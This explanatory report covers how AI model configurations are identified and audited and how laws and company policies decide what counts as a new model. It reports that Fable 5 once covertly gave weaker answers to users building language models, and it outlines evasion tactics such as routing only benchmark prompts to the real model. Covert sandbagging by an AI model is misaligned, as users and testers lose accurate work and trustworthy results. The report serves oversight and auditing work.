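Anthropic has done the reverse and given two names to one model. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, calls them "two configurations of a new large language model". They have the same weights, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went only to a small number of vetted partners. The September *System Card* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same way.

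To guard against hacking, a probe examines Fable 5's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. If a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. In the main API, a blocked request fails with an explanation unless the programmer has set up a fallback.

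On a test of attacking the Firefox browser, the unprotected model produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not publish a separate hacking score for Fable 5 because the safeguards triggered so consistently that its performance was nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though only after an average of 27 turns. Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks when Anthropic tested it with blocking and no fallback, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Depending on the setup, a tester could conclude that the same weights were extremely good at hacking, about as good as Opus 4.8, or unable to make any progress.

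The safeguards triggered a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic considers Fable 5 and Mythos 5 effectively equal in the rest. Fallbacks affect benchmarks with many science questions more. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the tasks in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers counted the fallback answers, but much lower when they scored refusals as failures.

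The two names do not cover every configuration. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that removed the biology safeguards but kept the hacking safeguards. The launch announcement calls this version Fable 5 in one place and Mythos 5 in another.

Anthropic also changed a safeguard within two days of the launch. At first, when a user asked for help building a leading language model, Fable 5 could deliberately give a less effective response without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). After an outcry, the company made the safeguard visible and admitted that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Anyone who tested Fable 5's skill at AI research before the change might have underestimated it and had no way to know.

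### Altered copies on other companies' servers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can host the model and sell access to it under its original name. Many of them save money by quantizing it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed to about a quarter, but rounding the weights changes some of the model's answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a statistical test described below to compare 31 copies of four Llama models, hosted by nine companies, with Meta's published weights. Eleven copies, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that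 would affect the answers.

The test could not show what the other companies had done. Besides compression, the causes could include extra training or an error in the hosting software. Liang is also a co-founder of Together AI, whose copies all passed. The paper discloses his role and says he did not share the results with the company before publication. Azure and Deepinfra also passed every test.

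### A special version for the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417, which put it second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta mentioned in its announcement that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". The weights it published under the name Llama 4 Maverick were different, and they ranked 32nd when LMArena added them.

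LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters. Developers routinely test variants before a release, and this entry had "Experimental" in its full name. But anyone who chose Llama 4 Maverick because of its rank received a different model from the one that had been ranked.

### Comparing answers from outside

An outsider who cannot see a model's weights can use Gao and colleagues' test to check whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The tester compares the service's answers with reference answers to the same prompts. For an open-weight model, the reference answers come from a copy that the tester runs from the published weights. For a closed model, they can be answers that the tester saved earlier from the same service.

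Language models choose their words partly at random, so two sets of answers will differ even if they come from the same model. The test therefore checks whether answers from different sets differ more than answers within a set. It lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token:

distance = (average matches within set A) + (average matches within set B) − 2 × (average matches between A and B)

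Suppose two 50-token answers from the same set match in 12 positions on average. If answers from different sets also match in 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the answers, divide them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

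With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, the test typically detected a compressed or otherwise altered model 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at telling a 16-bit copy from a 32-bit one. Hosting companies often return plain text instead of tokens, which makes comparison harder. Even so, the test always detected the substitution of a completely different model. It detected swaps between closely related Llama models about three times in four. Each audit of a commercial service cost less than a dollar.

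The distance is a poor guide to ability. Gao and colleagues compared it with differences in programming accuracy and found only a moderate correlation (R² = 0.39). Two bad models can be far apart because there are many ways to get a program wrong.

#### Later audits and how providers can evade them

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer from the service to each prompt. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the tester ranks that answer among about 100 from a local copy, using the local copy's token probabilities. If both come from the same model, the service's answer should be equally likely to land at any rank. The method requires a copy of the weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model.

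The same paper cites earlier research on how dishonest providers can escape detection. They can compress the model instead of replacing it, use a substitute for only some requests, or recognise benchmark questions and send those to the real model.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calculates how many queries it takes to catch a provider that substitutes only occasionally:

number of queries = ln(1/δ) ÷ (ε × q)

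Here, ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that a substituted answer is recognisable, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing the substitution. Each query detects the substitution with probability εq, so the chance of finding nothing in m queries is about e<sup>−mεq</sup>. Setting this equal to δ gives the formula. If a tenth of the requests go to the substitute, half of its answers are recognisable and the tester accepts a 5% risk, 60 queries are enough. If only one request in a hundred goes to the substitute, the tester needs 600. These figures are underestimates because answers from the named model sometimes look suspicious too.

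Honest providers also use different hardware and software, so a test based on a single reference copy may wrongly flag some of them. *API-TAIL* (2026) requires a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest provider in its evaluation. At that rate, a regulator who checked 30 honest services once each could expect up to three false alarms.

Closed services are harder to audit because outsiders see little besides the finished answers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) instead examines the reasoning summaries that some services display.

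#### Tracking token probabilities

Before a model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. These numbers contain much more information than the chosen token alone, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them in a very cheap test.

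One way to detect a change is to send the letter "x" to a model repeatedly, request one token in reply and average the log probability of each possible token. These averages vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because other customers' requests affect the calculation. The method therefore uses random reshuffling, as in Gao and colleagues' test, to judge whether two sets of averages differ by more than chance would explain.

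In experiments on five small open-weight models, ten samples from each version were enough to detect a single step of additional training. When the researchers deleted weights at random or by size, their new method reliably detected the loss of 0.1% of them, while Gao and colleagues' older test needed a loss of about half. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with the new method and $146 with the older one. Both methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of training that makes much smaller changes to the model.

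Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. All but three involved open-weight models, which customers might have expected to stay the same. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. They had no independent record of when changes had happened, so they set a high threshold and may have missed smaller changes.

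Many providers don't support this kind of monitoring. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities. A provider could also recognise the test prompt and return a stored reply. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token test there but not on OpenAI's own API.

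The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. Like any test that compares answers, it covers only the prompts the tester chooses. A filter that reacts only to hacking requests would probably leave the reply to "x" unchanged, so the test would miss the filter's removal.

### What a hash of the weights proves

A cryptographic hash can show whether two sets of weights are identical. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single weight produces a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a developer gave a regulator the hash of the weights it tested in March, an inspector with access to the developer's servers could check in June whether the files had changed.

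A hash of the weights contains no information about ability. Rounding one weight and retraining the whole model for hacking would both produce a new hash, and neither hash would show how much the model had changed. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use identical copies of the same weights, they would have the same hash even though they score very differently on hacking tests.

A matching hash also doesn't show that the server used those weights to answer a particular request. Cryptographers have developed proofs of this that can accompany each answer, but they are slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes per prediction for a small image model. Chauvin and colleagues cite a later one that needed several minutes for a language model with 13 billion weights. They also mention TOPLOC, a technique that takes much less computation but, like the slower proofs, depends on the provider's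 cooperation.

### The fields that identify a configuration

A capability test measures a configuration, so identifying what someone tested requires more than a model name or a hash. The necessary fields are:

- the snapshot, with a hash of its weights if the developer provides one;
- the number of bits per weight, the hosting company and its software;
- the system prompt;
- the reasoning effort, the limit on output length and the settings that control randomness;
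- the tools and the harness, including what the model can remember between requests;
- the routing rules and the snapshots of any other models that may answer;
- the version of the safeguards and what happens when they trigger;
- the means of access, such as a public app, an API or a restricted programme;
- the date of the test.

Artificial Analysis stated the effort settings for its September test of Fable 5.1 and said that it had used Anthropic's default fallback, which sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens, so the published score of 66 partly reflects their performance.

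An outside tester can record the effort, tools, means of access and date, but usually has to get the hash, routing rules and safeguard version from the developer. Whether the developer must tell anyone when one of these changes depends on how laws and company policies define a new model.

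## What counts as a new model in laws and company safety policies

Under the main laws and company safety policies, whether a developer must test, report or add safeguards depends on training compute, elapsed time, modifications and gains in capability, not on version labels. A company therefore cannot avoid a duty just by calling a model "5.1" instead of "6". But several of these rules apply to a "new" or "substantially modified" model without defining either term, so the developer has to decide whether it has made one.

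### The EU: one model from pretraining onwards

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document it. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can fine providers from 2 August 2026.

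A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission, often long before the model has a public name. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a deadline of two weeks after the provider meets the threshold or learns that it will. Because providers reserve their chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep counting, even after release. A model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain would cross the threshold if its provider later used another 2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning.

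A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Pointing to safeguards does not help, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

The guidelines also define where one model ends and another begins. The Commission found this hard because developers compress models, merge their weights and use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It settled on a broad definition in which a model begins with its large pretraining run and remains the same model whatever the same provider later does to it, before or after release. If a company pretrained one set of weights and sold four post-trained versions as 5, 5.1, 5.2 and 6, the Commission would regard all four as one model.

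Later versions still need review under the broad definition. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before important decisions. The guidelines do not specify how large a change has to be before the provider must repeat a particular test.

Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. They must update the report when they have reason to think that their argument for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples include further post-training, access to additional tools and more computing power while the model is answering, so a change of configuration can require an update even if the weights stay the same. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable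 models at least every six months, with exceptions, for instance if the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. The code allows lighter assessment of a model that is similar to, and at least as safe as, one the company has already assessed in full.

The Act mostly applies to models that a company places on the EU market. The Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Using an unreleased model only for research would probably not count, but having staff rely on it to run a product might.

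### When another company modifies the model

The Commission applies a different test when another company modifies the original provider's model. That company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission expects this when the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

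Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If another company spends 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on further training, it exceeds the limit of 10^25 and becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk. If the original developer did the same training, the model would still count as the same one. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, lists as one of the clarifications that the compute rule applies only to downstream companies.

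The Commission draws this distinction because the original provider is already responsible for assessing its own changes, but cannot reasonably foresee what a large modification by someone else will do. The limit is a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed number of FLOP would have penalised companies for choosing large models to modify.

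Many developers keep their training compute secret, and the guidelines provide a fallback for companies that cannot find out or estimate the original figure. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback limit for modifications is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If a developer had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP without disclosing it, the limit based on the actual figure would be about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 times the fallback.

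A third is a high limit for post-training. In Epoch AI's rough example, post-training that used a tenth as much compute as pretraining made up for a tenfold cut in pretraining. A company that did this to someone else's model would greatly change the model's capabilities without reaching the Commission's indicative limit. The company could still become a provider, because the limit is only a guide and the underlying test is whether the change is significant. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify what counts as significant, and advises companies to consider each case carefully.

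The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". It wanted to avoid burdening the many small companies that adapt existing models. A company that does become a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added.

### California and New York: "substantially modified"

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain would become a frontier model after another 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, whatever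 its developer called it.

Compute determines which models the law covers, but not when a developer has to report again. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the law's trigger for a public transparency report as "deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The developer must publish the report by the time it deploys the model.

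New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same trigger. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments replaced much of the original text with California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the transparency report as a copy of California's. The report gives the model's release date, languages and types of output, among other things.

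Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Each large developer therefore writes and publishes its own definition. One might choose a gain on a set of benchmarks and another an amount of post-training, so the same update could require a report from the first company but not from the second. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but they don't have to publish their definitions.

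New York could narrow these differences by adopting a rule that specifies what "substantially modified" means. Its law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the Act (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). In California, the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

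A separate provision of the original RAISE Act covered distilled models, which are small models that learn from larger ones, if the larger model was a frontier model and the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million (A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). In the final version, New York adopted California's definition of a covered model (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*), which depends on the model's own training compute. The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

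Companies that only host a model or build applications on it are not frontier developers under the New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A hosting company that compresses a model and sells it under the original name would therefore not have to report the change.

Both states also address models that a company has not released. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews the risks before using a frontier model extensively inside the company. Large developers must also send California summaries of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months. The public transparency report is due only when the developer deploys the model.

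China regulates the service rather than the model. Under its 2023 interim measures, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. The 2022 filing rules give the company ten working days to report a change in those details. They do not specify how much training or gain in capability makes an updated model a new one. The 2023 measures do not cover models that the public cannot use.

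### Company policies: from fixed intervals to judgement

The first company policies set numerical triggers for testing. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required a full round of tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold or three months of post-training improvements had accumulated. In December 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there had been a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

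These numbers lead to very different schedules. In one of Anthropic's examples, effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, it doubles in just under four months, quadruples in about seven and a half months, and grows sixfold in almost ten months. Google DeepMind's compute trigger would have been reached less than half as often as OpenAI's, although its three-month rule would usually have required a test sooner.

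In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its model evaluations from three months to six. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late because staff wanted more time to bring out the model's best performance. Even so, some of the tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answered. The company concluded that the short interval had led staff to put frequency ahead of quality. It also dropped a requirement to test with a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, because it couldn't reliably predict what a model six times larger could do.

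In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the compute trigger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months on all the company's public models and some internal ones. The reports do not accompany each release. Between them, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis in two situations:

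- It releases a model that it judges to be "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in use inside the company could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models already analysed. It then has 30 days.

The policy sets no number for "significantly". Before the rewrite, Anthropic had also used one of its own models as a reference point. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. This avoids having to define a new model, but Anthropic still has to decide what "clearly" means.

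OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in the same direction. OpenAI's April 2025 framework applied to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability that its existing safeguards report did not address. Its examples included incremental updates and distilled models that turned out much more capable than expected, significant new features for an existing model, and powerful agents available only to OpenAI's staff. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework required a risk assessment before the first release of a new frontier model, and another for a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. It also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that had reached certain "critical capability levels" for AI research. According to FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of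 the AI research levels as not reached.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

The threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy concerns the pace of progress across many models. The company considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as before and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

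Anthropic defines the doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms, for a ninefold increase in effective compute. At the doubled rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. At that pace, the old fourfold trigger would have required a full round of tests about every four months.

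Anthropic compares the current rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. "Sustained" means over at least three model generations, so the comparison depends partly on which models Anthropic counts as a generation. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further if it continues.

Anthropic has revised this definition repeatedly. The February 2026 wording referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into one, but did not make clear whether this meant progress in capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April the company specified capabilities. In July it added that a steady or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

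The threshold applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling, and in November 2026 the company relied on the second verb. The sequence appears in Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, which compares three versions of the company's filing to sell shares to the public:

| Date | Document | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
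| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider this model to have met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because the system card covers one model, while the filing covers the direction of the company's research. A regulator that looked only at the newest model would have concluded that nothing had happened.

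Letting expectations count makes sense because benchmark results for a finished model reflect research from months earlier, so a company that waited for those results would add safeguards after the work that required them. But outsiders have little to check. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models, the amount of acceleration or the date. METR had access to internal material, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from publishing the forecasts.

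The consequences of reaching this threshold are also unsettled. Anthropic's plans include ambitious security research and detailed logs of all critical AI development. Its policy also requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold for automated research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. The November determination was about the company's pace and did not name a model that had crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether the next report will need the review. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

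### Five cases under each regime

The table applies the rules to five changes that a developer might make. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind use their 2025 frameworks.

| Regime | Unchanged weights, new number | Heavy post-training, minor version step | Same weights, more reasoning time and tools | Small model trained on a larger one's outputs | Stronger model used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
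| EU | Same model, no new assessment | Same model, but the provider must assess the change | Same model, but signatories of the code may have to update their report | Unclear whether it is part of the larger model | Covered if essential to a service for others or if it affects people's rights |
| California and New York | Probably no report, though "new" has no definition | Report if the developer considers it substantially modified | Depends on the developer's definition | Report only if its own training exceeds 10^26 FLOP | No public report, but large developers must review extensive use |
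| Anthropic | Next regular Risk Report | Separate analysis if "significantly more capable" | Unclear whether this counts as releasing a more capable model | Separate analysis only if "significantly more capable" | Analysis within 30 days if risks are significantly higher |
| OpenAI | Existing reports probably still apply | Covered if the gain is unexpectedly large | Covered if existing reports no longer fit | Covered if the gain is unexpectedly large | Covered if an agent substantially advances the frontier |
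| Google DeepMind | No new assessment | Assessment if capabilities are materially better | Assessment if the company treats it as a new version with better capabilities | Assessment if it is a new frontier model | Review at certain levels of AI research skill |

None of these laws and policies requires a full new assessment just because a model's version number changed. The most is at stake when a developer releases a heavily post-trained model as a minor version update. All of the laws and policies can apply in that case, but outside the EU the duty to assess the model begins only when the developer judges that the capability gain or the modification is large enough. In the EU, providers must assess risk continuously, but they still choose which tests to repeat.

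Rules about models are hard to apply when a developer adds reasoning time or tools, because the model itself has not changed. A developer in California could reasonably argue that a model with unmodified weights is not a "substantially modified version". The EU's code handles this case best, because its trigger is whether the safety argument still holds, and it lists tools and computing power during use as possible reasons it might not.

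Compute thresholds can miss a capable model made by distillation. A developer could train a large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, keep it for internal use, and sell a small model trained on its outputs with 10^25 FLOP. In California, the large model would be a frontier model but would not need a public report, and the small one would not be a frontier model even if it had most of the large one's abilities. Under the Commission's definition, the two might count as stages of one model, because the guidelines mention distillation as one of the ways a provider develops a model. But if the small model had a large pretraining run of its own, it could also count as a new model under the same guidelines.

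### Why drafters left the judgement open

The American laws and the company policies all depend on the developer's judgment of what counts as a new or significantly changed model. The EU does not let the original provider decide what counts as a new model, but it relies on the provider to notice when a risk assessment is out of date.

The Commission rejected a list of capabilities as unfeasible because general-purpose models can do so many things. It chose compute as an "imperfect proxy" that companies could estimate fairly easily, and reserved the right to change its approach as the technology developed. For modifications, it kept a general test of significance alongside the compute threshold so that it could consider unusual cases individually.

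Anthropic's experience of trying to follow its own rules led it to replace prescribed tests with a requirement to argue that its models are safe. Its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical, and specific methods went out of date as research advanced. A fixed test could also miss a danger that nobody had anticipated when writing it. The company concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

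These are sound reasons for not writing a benchmark score into a law, but weaker ones for letting the developer decide in private whether an update is a substantial modification. In California and New York, the public can read a large developer's definition of that term and the reports on updates that met that definition, but neither law requires the developer to announce that it examined an update and found it too small to report.

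Developers can change the thresholds they set for themselves. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects a leading company to modify a threshold if one of its models technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and no longer reads such policies literally. Anthropic at least records its changes in a public log, which shows that the definition of its acceleration threshold changed in April and July 2026, a few months before the company announced that it had met the threshold.

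## Training compute and effective compute as measures

Several laws apply to models based on their training compute. A developer can work out a model's training compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used to train it, so the figure doesn't depend on the model's name.

### Counting the operations

For each token of training text, every parameter (another word for a weight) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again. The total is six per parameter per token, which gives the formula in the European Commission's guidelines:

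training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Training compute depends as much on the number of tokens as on model size, so size alone is a poor guide to it. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because it trained on about a tenth as many tokens.

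Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should use the number of active parameters. If the model above had a trillion parameters but used only 200 billion per token, the estimate would still be 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Using the full trillion would give 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second method multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips reached. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 1.8 × 10^25 operations in about 53 days.

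The 40% is often a guess, and assuming 50% would raise the estimate to 2.25 × 10^25. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model and data when it can. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. It recommends reporting both.

The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a run that took 1.04 × 10^25, just over the EU's threshold. The Commission also counts every operation equally, however many bits the numbers have, whereas the US measure of chip performance gives more weight to operations on longer numbers.

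### What goes into the total

The formula covers one pass through one body of data, but developers also use compute to write training material, train helper models and run experiments that fail. The Commission's general rule is to count whatever contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Use of compute | Counted by the Commission? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and post-training of the model itself | Yes |
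| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model that this one learns from | No |
| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Failed experiments and research that only teaches the staff something | No |
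| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The rule on discarded samples can make a large difference. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of practice answers and its developer keeps the best tenth. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the remaining trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

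The gap was far wider for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took 10^11, so a count that left out the games would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

Developers and their critics disagree about which compute to leave out of the count. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends excluding repeated calculations and abandoned branches of training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) objects that such exclusions would let developers game the count. It proposes counting all of a project's compute except what went into existing open resources or into work done purely to reduce risks to society.

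### Why regulators chose it

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using training compute as a measure. A developer must plan a large run in advance, so it can estimate the compute before the model exists. The calculation takes little effort, and the developer can report the result without revealing much about how the model works. Training with more compute also costs more, so a threshold mostly spares small companies.

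A developer can't lower a model's training compute by renaming it or choosing different benchmarks. Using less compute with the same methods would usually produce a weaker model. Researchers have established this relationship in scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall as compute grows.

### How ability separates from compute

Scaling laws hold the training method fixed, but developers keep improving their methods. If training efficiency triples in a year, developers can match a model that took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train by using 6 × 10^24 FLOP a year later. The later model can do the same things as the first, but it falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

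According to Erben and colleagues, leading developers have generally used such savings to build stronger models, so their total training compute has kept rising. The models that slip under a fixed threshold are more likely to come from companies that are catching up.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because a little of it can add a lot of ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written jointly with Google DeepMind staff, compares GPT-4o with o1, which probably started from GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. The article estimates, as a best guess, that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Adding 10% to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP gives 1.98 × 10^25, and that increase is well within the Commission's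 margin of error.

Developers can also leave the weights alone and let the model reason for longer. GPT-6 Astra scores 14 index points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, with no extra training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold could match one above it this way. The method has limits, since a model of GPT-4's level might be unable to make use of 100,000 times its normal computing power.

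Adding computation at the time of use to the threshold would be awkward, because a model's legal status would then depend on how people used it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing thresholds and found that all of them ignore it. The EU's code of practice treats it as a possible reason to update a safety report, but only for models that the AI Act already covers.

Distillation can produce the largest discrepancy. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of its larger "teacher" model with 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a student of the 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP model would need 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A modern general-purpose model might not compress so well. Whatever the ratio, the Commission would not count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total.

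### How fast methods improve

A regulator could in principle lower the threshold each year to keep pace with better methods, but it would need to know how fast methods improve, and estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the published estimates, including those from Ho and colleagues (2024), Whitfill and colleagues (2025), Scher (2025) and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each estimate is the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls in a year.

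| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
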